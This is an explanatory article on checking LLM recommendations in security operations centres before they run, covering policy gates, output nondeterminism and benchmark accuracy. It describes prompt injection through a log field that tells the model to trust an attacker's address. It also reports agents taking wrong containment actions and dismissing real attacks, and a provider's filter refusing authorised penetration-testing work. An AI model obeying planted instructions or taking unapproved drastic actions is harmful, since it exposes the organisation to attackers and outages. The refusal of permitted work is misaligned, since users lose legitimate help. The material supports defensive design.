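# Checking AI-generated security recommendations before they act

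## What do deterministic controls and AI recommendations each do in security work?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its daily work is judging alerts, the automatic warnings that something on the network looks wrong, and deciding whether to cut a computer off from the network, disable an account, block an address, or close the alert without acting. Software has taken some of these actions for years by following fixed rules. SOCs now also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to review the evidence and recommend an action. These recommendations can be wrong, and they can differ between runs on the same evidence. The tools that carry out the action do not correct for this. An isolation command cuts off whichever computer it names, so any checking has to happen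 between the recommendation and the command.

### From alert to action

Suppose that at two in the morning a company server starts connecting to several hundred of the company's other machines, which it has never done before. The server and the firewalls and applications around it record their activity in logs. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers these logs, compares them with a baseline of ordinary activity, and raises an alert when a rule or filter matches. It can do this only for machines that send it their logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, which hold the accounts of a Windows network. Its SIEM can't detect activity on the other two.

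Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software is a second source of alerts and runs on the computers themselves. It monitors the programs on a machine and, when the SOC commands it, can stop a program or disconnect the whole machine from the network.

Alerts from both sources then go to a third tool, a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform. It follows playbooks, which list the steps to take for particular kinds of events, and can run some of those steps on its own, such as quarantining a system or revoking a password. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) examines a financial-sector SOC where the SOAR platform also keeps the case file, which contains the alerts, the playbook and the record of what the analyst did.

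The analyst opens the case and decides whether the alert is true or a false positive, an alert raised when nothing is wrong. A false negative is a real attack that raises no alert, so nobody opens a case for it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre considers too many false positives the more common problem, because security teams prefer to collect too much data rather than too little. It warns of "alert fatigue", in which analysts miss real incidents or respond to them late. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) adds a shortage of skilled staff and the monotony of junior analysts' work, and links the combination to burnout, high turnover and slower handling of critical events.

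At this point, in the arrangement that Barbieri and colleagues tested, the model receives the case file and returns a sequence of actions from a fixed list, which the analyst then reviews. The model does not execute or approve any actions. Commercial products go further. In August 2026, the security company SentinelOne announced that its AI could investigate alerts, reach verdicts and carry out responses, with each customer deciding where it must stop for a person's approval (Help Net Security, *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*).

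Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued LLMs for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. The study admitted only people who had already used LLMs, so unfamiliarity does not explain their reluctance. Participants attributed it mainly to their own SOCs' lack of readiness and to colleagues who would rely too much on the output, rather than to the models. This shifted their worry from false positives towards false negatives, where a model dismisses an attack and nobody looks at it again.

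### Fixed rules and uncertain verdicts

A deterministic control gives the same result whenever its inputs and rules are the same. One example is a firewall rule that blocks every connection from outside the company to a certain port. Anyone who has the rule and the details of a connection attempt can work out the result, even a year later.

A model's verdict that a login is malicious is a probabilistic estimate. For example, an employee's account might sign in from a new country, late at night, on a device the company has not seen before. The employee may be travelling, or someone may have stolen her password, and the evidence does not settle which. The model will be wrong in some share of such cases even when the software works as intended. An LLM usually adds another source of chance, because its written verdict may differ on a second run.

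A deterministic control can be wrong too. A rule that raises an alert after ten failed logins will also raise one for an employee who has forgotten her password. Because the rule is deterministic, the error repeats and somebody can trace it. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a field chief technology officer at Splunk, a SIEM vendor, recalls that when older automation failed, the cause was usually plain: a rule had misfired, a setting needed adjusting or a data source was missing. He says LLM-based systems interpret context and make judgement calls.

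Despite that advantage, SOCs did not simply write more playbooks, partly because many playbooks are not programs. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), most of those in use are narrative text in Word files, PDFs and internal wikis, and converting them into a form that machines can execute takes a lot of manual work. Executable playbooks need experts to configure them and go out of date as systems and attacks change, according to *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026). Addington, in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, a workshop paper of February 2026, calls playbooks brittle because they fail once an attack leaves the path the writer foresaw. *AgentSOC* (2026) adds that static playbooks struggle to distinguish high-impact interventions from low-impact ones. For example, a step that reads "isolate the server" applies equally to a print server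 and a payroll server unless the writer added a branch.

Most of these critics propose replacing the playbook with an AI system, and SentinelOne, which makes the same complaint, sells one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre has no such interest, but it agrees about the upkeep. It warns that neither SIEM nor SOAR is a "set and forget" tool, and considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced team. Collecting more data does not solve the problem either. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) notes that having the events in one place does not determine which response to perform, and that turning an alert straight into a blocking rule is risky on networks where machines share addresses or change them. The rule may block a colleague's laptop that has since been assigned the attacker's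 old address.

A model can take in evidence that nobody arranged in advance, such as a log line, an administrator's note and a report on a new kind of attack, and propose a step for that combination. It can also do this for alerts that no analyst would have reached. SentinelOne reports more than 8,500 critical investigations a day across its customers, but that figure is not evidence of how often the product is right.

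The flexibility can also cause failures, and Addington describes three hypothetical examples. In the first, a model wrongly classifies the address of a Microsoft update server as malicious and blocks it, so the whole company stops receiving patches. In the second, it detects that a server is working unusually hard, fails to account for the maintenance calendar entry that explains why, and stops a backup. Bad playbooks could cause such failures too. The third, prompt injection, is specific to systems that take instructions in ordinary language. An attacker plants text in the data a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, an attacker can write an instruction to add their address to the list of trusted ones, and put it in the field of a web request that normally names the browser. The web server copies that field into its log, which the model then receives as part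 of the evidence.

### The login server

The model reviews the case of the server that began opening connections at two in the morning, finds a pattern typical of an attack spreading between machines, and recommends isolating the server. The recommendation is reasonable on that evidence, but the server is a domain controller, the machine that checks the password of everyone in the company who logs in. It is a Tier-0 asset, a system that most others depend on.

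In the first case, the cause was innocent, such as a new inventory tool that an administrator had scheduled for the night. Isolation blocks most of a machine's network traffic but keeps its link to the security service open, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Tests Automatic Device Isolation in Defender for Endpoint*. If no second controller takes over, employees arriving in the morning cannot sign in to shared systems. The people who would reverse the mistake may also be locked out if their tools check passwords against the same server.

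Something similar seems to have happened without a language model. In *Stop Defender isolating Domain Controllers*, an administrator posting as IanFlood (2025) complained that Microsoft's EDR product kept isolating his company's domain controllers, always because of the same detection rule. He set the rule's alert to close automatically when a domain controller triggered it, but the servers still stayed isolated until someone released them manually. He then tried to exempt them from that rule, but found that the product allowed exclusions only for files, folders and processes. This is one user's unverified account, but it shows a deterministic control repeating the same disruptive action.

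If the attack is real, an attacker who controls a domain controller can copy the password data of every account, create new administrators and reach most of the machines on the network. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks. In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller is the main machine from which the ransomware spreads. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for them. The 78% figure is uncertain, because another Microsoft post gives it for high-value assets "such as a domain controller", which is a wider class. Microsoft also sells protection against these attacks. Still, if ransomware can encrypt hundreds or thousands of devices within minutes, as Microsoft describes, a recommendation can rarely wait in a queue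 until morning.

A partial response can leave attackers a way back in, as one of Microsoft's own cases shows. Attackers with the Akira ransomware broke into a manufacturer, obtained a domain administrator's credentials and connected to the domain controller. From there they mapped the network, tried to weaken the antivirus settings and created two new administrator accounts. When they started the ransomware on the controller, Microsoft's software blocked two of the accounts they held and the device they had connected from, but the controller stayed reachable. The attackers logged back in with the second new account, which they had not used before, and began encrypting other machines over the network. The software contained the controller only then, which Microsoft says blocked the encryption on the devices its product covered.

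If the model raises a false alarm about this server, the company may immediately halt its own work by acting on it. If the model misses a real attack, or its correct recommendation waits too long for an answer, the attacker gets the time he needs. Barbieri and colleagues warn about both isolating a production system without approval and delaying containment. They also warn about an easily overlooked danger, restoring a machine before anyone has preserved the evidence on it.

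Sometimes there is an option between isolating the server and leaving it alone. For domain controllers, Microsoft offers a narrower containment that blocks the traffic an attacker would use and keeps the login service running. Full automatic isolation, which Microsoft was testing in 2026, applies only to employees' workstations, according to product documentation quoted in trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*. Microsoft set this limit in advance by type of machine, rather than basing it on how certain a detection is.

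### Propose, check, execute

More generally, the same idea divides the work among three components. The model produces a recommendation that names an action, a target and usually a reason. The policy gate, a separate check in ordinary code, decides whether to allow the action, block it or escalate it to a person, for example by looking up the target in a list of critical systems. A third component executes commands only after the gate has allowed them. For the login server, the model would request isolation, the gate would find the machine on the Tier-0 list and pass the request to the analyst on duty, and the EDR software would do nothing in the meantime.

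Addington builds his system this way and treats the model as an "untrusted proposer", on the assumption that an attacker will eventually manipulate it. Barbieri and colleagues place the check earlier. Their model only drafts plans for an analyst, and the check runs before the analyst relies on the draft, because a plan that breaks the rules can look sensible to a tired reader. In both designs, the check applies the same rules to the proposed action whether the model reasoned well, reasoned badly, or followed an instruction planted by an attacker.

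The division is much older than language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, Anderson described the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program against a list of what its user may do. He required that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that no access can bypass it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Schneider worked out what such monitors can achieve if they watch a system step by step and halt it before a violation in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). *More Enforceable Security Policies* extended the analysis to monitors that drop or insert single actions and let the rest continue.

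The gate is a short set of rules, with the model kept outside it, because Anderson's last requirement calls for complete testing and nobody can test an LLM completely. Schneider's result shows that the kind of monitor he describes can guarantee that a forbidden step never happens, but not that a necessary step eventually does. This limit matters for the login server, because a gate that refuses every isolation of a Tier-0 asset prevents the self-inflicted outage but also blocks isolation during a real attack.

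## Why can the same alert get different answers, and can that be prevented?

Suppose the analyst on duty sends the login server case to the model twice, with the same logs and prompt. The model recommends isolating the server the first time and watching it the second. This difference matters even with a policy gate in place, because the gate would escalate the recommendation to isolate the server but not the one to watch it.

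### Sampling

An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software called the sampler picks one. If "isolate" has a probability of 0.6 and "monitor" 0.4, a sampler that picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities will write "monitor" in about two runs out of five, and the rest of the answer will usually be consistent with that word.

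The temperature setting controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 1, it uses the probabilities as the model calculated them. At 0.5, the odds in this example move from 60:40 to about 69:31. At zero, the sampler always takes the most likely token.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which open-source models answered each multiple-choice question in a general-knowledge test ten times. A model counted as consistent on a question if it gave the same letter at least nine times. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) was consistent on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3 and 50% at temperature 1. Three models with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96–99% of questions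 at the lower temperature and 87–98% at the higher one.

A model's overall score can hide this instability. The untuned version of the same Llama model got about 59% of the questions right at temperature 0.3, and that score barely changed between repeats, yet its answers were consistent on only 53% of them. A SOC could likewise see steady accuracy from week to week while the verdict on a given alert keeps changing.

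### Rounding and server load

A model can still give different answers to the same request at temperature zero, even though the sampler no longer draws at random. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how this happens. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

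The order can change with the number of requests the server is handling. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides each sum among the cores of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most LLMs. When the lab processed one row of numbers alone, and then the same row in a batch of 2,048, the two results for that row differed. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the cores finish their work at unpredictable moments, but when the lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical. A customer can't see how busy the server is, so the answer seems to change at random. No information passes from one customer's request to another's.

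*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect a model's answer. It found the largest effects in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In these models, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Most rounding differences don't change the answer, because the most likely token stays the same. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities themselves vary. They ran four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, 50 times per configuration, and recorded the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was concentrated in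 probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and was negligible near 0 and 1.

The reason lies in the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens whose scores are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)).

If rounding raises the difference between the scores by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, while a probability of 0.99 becomes only 0.991. An obvious phishing message will therefore probably get the same verdict on every run. The verdict is more likely to flip on an ambiguous case such as the employee's late-night login from a new country. (Fu and colleagues used exam questions, so this is an extrapolation.)

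Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, but about the same amount across all sizes of one model family, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, instead concluded that large models are inherently less repeatable. They recommended small models for regulated work at banks, whose auditors may need to reproduce a decision months or years later. They tested five models on three financial tasks at temperatures 0 and 0.2, with 16 runs for each combination and 480 in all. At temperature 0, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, produced identical text every time. On questions about company filings, Llama 3.3 70B produced identical text in 75% of runs, Mistral Medium in 56% and GPT-OSS-120B in 12.5%.

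The data do not support such a general rule. Even when all 16 runs were identical, the paper's own confidence interval includes a true rate of about 81%. The five models also came from different makers and did not all run on the same service, so the effect of size cannot be separated from the effects of their other differences. Pinhanez and colleagues found the opposite, that larger models were more consistent. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team compared. Pinhanez and colleagues compared a single letter, which is closer to a SOC's verdict on an alert. Khatchadourian and Franco compared the whole text, which is closer to an incident report, and required it to match character for character. A longer text has more places where two runs can differ.

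Consistency also depended on the form of the answer. At temperature 0.2, four of the five models still wrote identical database queries in every run, while one small model's answers about company filings fell from 100% identical to 56%. A database query has fewer acceptable forms than a paragraph. This is one argument for having a security model choose from a fixed list of permitted actions (a closed action vocabulary) instead of describing the response in its own words.

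### Changes to the model and to the evidence

Cloud companies may also put a new version of a model behind an existing name without telling anyone, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS*. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" that helps customers notice changes on its side. It also lets them set a seed, a number that fixes the sampler's random draws, but promises only "mostly consistent" results.

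Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe such a change from the customer's side. They had built a tool for penetration testing, in which a company authorises an attack on its own systems to find weaknesses. Midway through the project, the part that wrote test prompts began refusing work it had done the week before, because the provider had changed its safety filter. Their own code was the same. They recommend requesting a dated version of a model and running a fixed set of test cases before each campaign to catch changes early. A SOC could use old alerts with known correct verdicts as its test cases. Running test cases is more dependable than requesting a dated model, because the provider may still update the filter applied to that model.

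Even an unchanged model may receive different evidence on the second run. Many tools search a store of past incidents or threat reports and add what they find to the prompt. If two documents score equally in the search, their order can vary, which changes the prompt. Khatchadourian and Franco give this as one reason why setting the temperature to zero had not been enough to produce consistent answers in their earlier runs. Their software now sorts the results by relevance, then by document section, then by fixed identifiers, which leaves no ties.

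Sometimes the same alert gets a different answer because the evidence has changed. A service that rates internet addresses may have no record of one at two in the morning and list it as malicious by noon, in which case a different verdict is correct. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of rerun to separate such changes from variation in the model. In a live rerun the system looks everything up again, while in a controlled replay it receives saved responses. Saving the first run's responses is not quite enough, because the second run may ask for something the first did not, and the replay needs a rule for handling that request.

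### Long chains of steps

This problem arises with agents, systems in which the model chooses a tool, reads the result and then chooses the next step. An agent may make dozens of these choices while investigating an alert, and if one differs on a second run, the steps after it can differ too. Noumi and colleagues show that if each decision has at most probability κ of repeating, given that all earlier decisions repeated, then the probability that two runs agree on all L decisions is at most κ^L. For 40 decisions and κ = 0.99, that limit is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

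| Decisions made by the model | At most 0.99 each | At most 0.999 each |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 96% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |

Noumi and colleagues conclude that removing decisions from the model helps far more than lowering the temperature, because the number of decisions is the exponent. The conclusion seems right, but the exponent alone doesn't establish it. Cutting 40 decisions to 20 raises the limit to 82%, but so does halving each decision's chance of changing, from 1% to 0.5%. Removing decisions has the advantage because ordinary code makes them the same way every time. A lower temperature makes the model choose the most likely option more often, but rounding can still reverse two nearly tied options, even at temperature zero.

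Suppose 38 of the 40 decisions each repeat with probability 0.999, and the other two, which are close calls, each repeat with probability 0.8. The whole run then repeats about 62% of the time. Making the 38 easy decisions perfectly repeatable raises this only to 64%, whereas moving the two close calls into code raises it to 96%.

In their own tool, Noumi and colleagues use code to sort files before the model sees them and to assign most severity ratings from a table. They also cap the number of turns an agent may take. For the login server, code could check whether the machine is a domain controller, fetch the maintenance calendar and collect the last day's logins, in the same order for every alert. The model would then only have to judge what the results mean. The argument for this approach is based more on calculation than on measurement, although two of the team's customers complained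 that repeated scans of unchanged code produced different numbers of findings.

*Replayable Financial Agents* measured how consistently AI agents repeat their decisions and tool calls. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs on invented cases, covering 12 combinations of model and task. In one task, which resembles alert triage, an agent reviews a suspicious payment and decides to escalate, dismiss or investigate. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 82% of these payment alerts but called its tools in the same order for only 44%. On a second task, dealing with faulty data records, the figures were 84% and 26%. GPT-OSS 20B was more consistent in its tool sequence than in its decisions on the payment alerts, repeating the sequence in all eight runs for 92% of them and the decision for 86%.

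These percentages are hard to compare with others for two reasons. First, the software recorded a default decision when it could not find a valid one in an answer, which may account for some of the agreement. Second, agreement depends on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the chance that k runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A vendor who tests consistency with three runs will therefore look better than one who uses eight, even if their products are equally variable.

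In July 2026, Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* repeated the exercise with newer models and more detailed records. It ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 cases and kept the 570 of 600 runs that belonged to complete groups. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

| What the study compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
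|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95% | 94% |
| Names and order of tools | 69% | 67% |
| Tools with their inputs and results | 52% | 45% |

Even the first row's average of 95% could mean that one run differed from the other two in as many as one case in seven, because each case was run only three times. Some differences counted in the last row are harmless, such as a reworded reason for escalating, but others affected what information the model had. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs. But its search for earlier fixes found nothing in one run, while a different search term in the other two found a record of 50 similar cases.

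The same study also tested two small, locally run models on a different task that required the same four tools in every case. In 99 of 100 groups, the decision, text and tool calls were identical across all eight runs. The remaining group was excluded because of formatting errors. This fits the argument for removing choices, but the models and task both differed from those in the main test, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed procedure.

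### Deterministic inference

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of server load by rewriting kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the GPU, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three operations add up long rows of numbers and so needed the change: a normalisation step, matrix multiplication, and attention, which relates each token to the ones before it.

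When a batch is large, an ordinary kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. When a batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. A batch-invariant kernel either leaves those cores idle or uses the same split for every batch size, and either way it runs somewhat slower. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a blog post by Morph, a company that sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. That is one vendor's figure, and the overhead presumably varies with the model, hardware and load.

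The technique is now available outside the lab. The lab released code with its post (Willison, 2025), and Joshi and colleagues describe deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running LLMs. These modes still cause noticeable slowdowns. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts the lower speed. It also has to keep its hardware and software versions fixed, because the same kernel may produce different values on another GPU.

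Customers of a hosted model usually can't do this. They control the prompt and sometimes the temperature and seed, but the provider chooses the kernels, processes their requests in batches with other people's, and decides when to update the model. A complete record of the customer's settings would still not include the batch size.

Joshi and colleagues argue that bitwise determinism shouldn't be the default goal because it hides how uncertain a model is. If "isolate" has a probability of 0.6 and "monitor" 0.4, a system at temperature zero may answer "isolate" every time, and the analyst never learns that "monitor" had a probability of 0.4. Results from Pinhanez and colleagues give this argument some support. For the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 73% of the consistent answers were correct at temperature 0.3 and 86% at temperature 1. Fewer answers were consistent at the higher temperature,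 but consistency there was a better sign that an answer was correct.

This is a good objection to relying on a single answer at temperature zero. It is much weaker against batch-invariant kernels, because they also work with sampling. A SOC could run the same alert with ten different seeds, count how many runs gave each verdict, and still reproduce each run later.

### Repeatable and wrong

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In the multiple-choice trials, Mixtral 8x7B, one of the larger models, gave consistent answers to 99% of questions at temperature 0.3, but those answers were wrong on 29% of all questions.

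*DFAH-Bench* includes a test that is closer to approving security actions. Khatchadourian wrote 108 banking situations in which an explicit rule determined whether a proposed action should be allowed, blocked or sent for review. He gave each one three times to two AI judges, one that wrote out its verdict and one that returned a category with probabilities. The category judge was more repeatable, with average agreement of 98.7% against 93.1%, but only 54.5% of its answers matched the rule, against 82.6% for the other judge. Someone who chose between them by repeatability would therefore have picked the less accurate one. The category judge was wrong all three times in 46 situations, compared with 9 for the other judge. It never allowed a forbidden action, but it blocked 40 of 107 requests that the rule permitted and allowed 36 of 108 that lacked necessary evidence.

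Records can also agree with one another and still be incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or every tool call from the records of 48 runs. The records still agreed perfectly because the same calls were missing from each. Finding every deletion required comparing the records with a separate log from the component that had executed the calls.

Finally, repeatability applies only to identical inputs. In another part of the study, Khatchadourian changed the layout of the data and renamed the identifiers of tool calls without changing the meaning. After he subtracted each judge's ordinary variation between runs, the category judge changed its verdict more often than the other judge by 10 percentage points. Joshi and colleagues likewise found that models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often failed when the prompt was paraphrased or reordered. In a SOC,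 an update to the EDR software could rename a field in the logs, and an attacker can choose the name of a malicious file. Deterministic inference doesn't protect against either, because the altered alert is a new input, and the model may give it a different verdict and then repeat that verdict every time.

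## How often are AI security recommendations right?

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide in a SOC because real attacks are rare. Suppose a company gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks. A tool that closes every alert as harmless is right 9,990 times, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A second tool that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts is far more useful, but its accuracy is lower, at 99.0%.

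On an average day the second tool flags about 9.5 real attacks and 100 harmless alerts, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are real. That may be acceptable if analysts review the alarms, because they read about 110 alerts instead of 10,000. But if the tool isolated a computer at every alarm, it could disconnect about 100 healthy machines a day.

### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of real attacks that a tool flags, here 95%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, here about 9%. More harmless alerts leave recall unchanged but lower precision. If π is the share of alerts that are real, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless alerts that the tool wrongly flags, then

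precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The table shows the precision of the same tool, with r = 95% and f = 1%, at four companies.

| Share of alerts that are real | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Estimates of the share of security alerts that are false differ widely. *CORTEX* (2025) cites industry reports in which 40–45% of alerts are false, and research in which about 99% are. Precision measured at one company, or on a test set with many attacks, may therefore not hold elsewhere.

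### Verdicts on alerts

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 100 security alerts, half of them real attacks. GPT-5 judged 98 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96. Claude caught all 50 attacks but wrongly flagged 4 of the 50 harmless alerts. At that rate, a company with 10,000 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, would get about 800 false alarms a day. On a second set of 35 alerts, 5 of them real attacks, Claude was 89% accurate, compared with 86% for dismissing every alert as harmless.

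Some benchmarks resemble an analyst's work less closely than others. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticizes Meta's CyberSOCEval for turning defenders' tasks into multiple-choice questions. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) instead had the model investigate one alert at a time by searching a working SIEM for evidence. They replayed four days of recorded activity that included an attack and drew 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of them from the attack. GPT-4.1 investigated each alert under five common agent designs.

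The best design, which made up to three searches before deciding, closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40%) as harmless. Its accuracy still comes to about 93% because it raised only one false alarm. The worst design missed 70% of the attack alerts.

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. One design, which chose each search after reading the last result, closed 99% of attack alerts when no search returned a record and 30% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing, but the agents often treated it as a sign that the alert was harmless. This mistake is hard to see in overall accuracy because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks.

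Asking the model to review its own verdicts made them less accurate. One design changed 95 verdicts on review, 79 of which had been right. Another changed 157, of which 132 had been right.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the five designs did, and uses separate agents to challenge and judge each verdict. It missed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false alarms. This is a large improvement, but at the same rates, about 92% of alarms would still be false at the company with 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts.

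The attack alerts were also very similar. All but five came from two kinds of web scanning, in which an attacker probes a site for hidden pages or weak software. The new system missed four of the other five, but it caught 19 of 20 in a second scenario with more varied attacks.

The 40% figure may not apply to current models, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. The choice of model also matters. On a subset of 300 alerts, the new system caught 93% of attack alerts with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, but 9% with the older Llama 3.1 8B.

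Newer models have also done badly at finding attacks without an alert to start from. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, the security company Simbian gave 11 leading models a threat briefing and a database of real Windows records. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the malicious activity in every category of attacker behaviour tested. Across more than 880 runs, no model passed. One weak category was enough to fail a model, so this result does not show how much the models found on average. Simbian sells software that it says makes up for such weaknesses.

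### Recommended actions

A correct verdict can still lead to a bad action. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) compared a model's recommendations with what human defenders did. Their software searches the logs and puts what it finds into the prompt. The data came from an exercise in which one team attacked a Windows network and another defended it. The attackers obtained a fraudulent certificate, used it to impersonate the administrator and moved to the domain controller. The researchers divided the attack into three periods of about five minutes and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which defences to use in each.

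| Window | Claude's recommendations | Matched the defenders' actions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 2 of 3 |

Averaged over the windows, recall was 89% and precision 76%. But these averages came from only 11 recommendations, 8 of which matched. Even if the 11 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share that match would be about 39% to 94%. They were not independent, because the windows followed one another in a single attack. The researchers had also developed their log searches using the same kinds of attack they tested.

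The scores also depend on what counts as a match. The two unmatched recommendations in the first window were to disable a user and reset a password. The defenders did both in the second window, so Claude may have been early rather than wrong. The researchers were lenient elsewhere, counting a password reset as covered whenever Claude recommended disabling the account. Without that allowance, average recall would be 75%. They also treated isolating the domain controller as equivalent to restarting it, although a restart may interrupt logins for a few minutes while isolation lasts until someone reverses it.

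In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) let models carry out the actions in a simulator. In each incident, a phishing email leads to a stolen password and then an attempt to steal data. The model has 15 steps to search logs, read emails, isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts. Barnes ran four models on 40 incidents each. The last column of the table can be derived from the other two.

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | With at least one wrong action | Share of those in which it acted |
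|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they usually also acted against something harmless. They took about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with more restraint because it took a wrong action in only 45% of all incidents. Much of that advantage came from acting less often, and in the 25 incidents where it did act, its record was close to the other models'. Holding back can also do harm when the attack is real, and the scoring did not penalise models for failing to contain it.

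The models looked up trusted evidence about the target before taking 38% to 54% of their actions, depending on the model. The prompt listed all the containment tools, each with an example, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The incidents also contained planted instructions, so the error rates may be higher than in ordinary work.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, tested more recent models on what to do after a break-in. They attacked ten cloud servers, copied the disks and gave the copies and the alerts to 23 models. Each model had to report what had happened and write a plan for repairing the server. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 72.4% across detection and planning. Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, GPT-5.5 by 34.7 percentage points. The models tended to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest, so a plan might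 delete a program that mines cryptocurrency but leave the scheduled task that reinstalls it. No model found and fixed everything on any server. Three LLMs graded the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts, so grading mistakes may affect the scores.

### Types of error

The most familiar error is a false alarm. In one case from Tsegai and colleagues, an agent classified seven successful logins to one mailbox within three minutes as an attack. A mail program reconnecting could also produce this pattern, and another agent in the system reversed the classification.

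The opposite error is closing an attack as harmless. The new system missed one attack in the second scenario. An agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan and found nothing except the original alert. The agents meant to challenge and judge the verdict agreed with it. A missed attack is harder to discover than a false alarm, because no employee complains about a disconnected computer.

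A model can also recognise an attack but name the wrong target for the response. When Cadet and colleagues asked whose account was in use on an infected computer, GPT-4 gave the computer's own account instead of the employee's. Disabling the computer's account would have left the employee's open. In another case, GPT-5.2 listed Microsoft addresses among the servers an attacker might be using. A SOC that blocked everything on the list could cut its company off from patches, as in Addington's example.

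A recommendation may name the right target but propose an action that is too drastic or too weak. Isolating the domain controller is excessive if blocking one account would stop the attacker. The plans in *SecRespond* often did too little.

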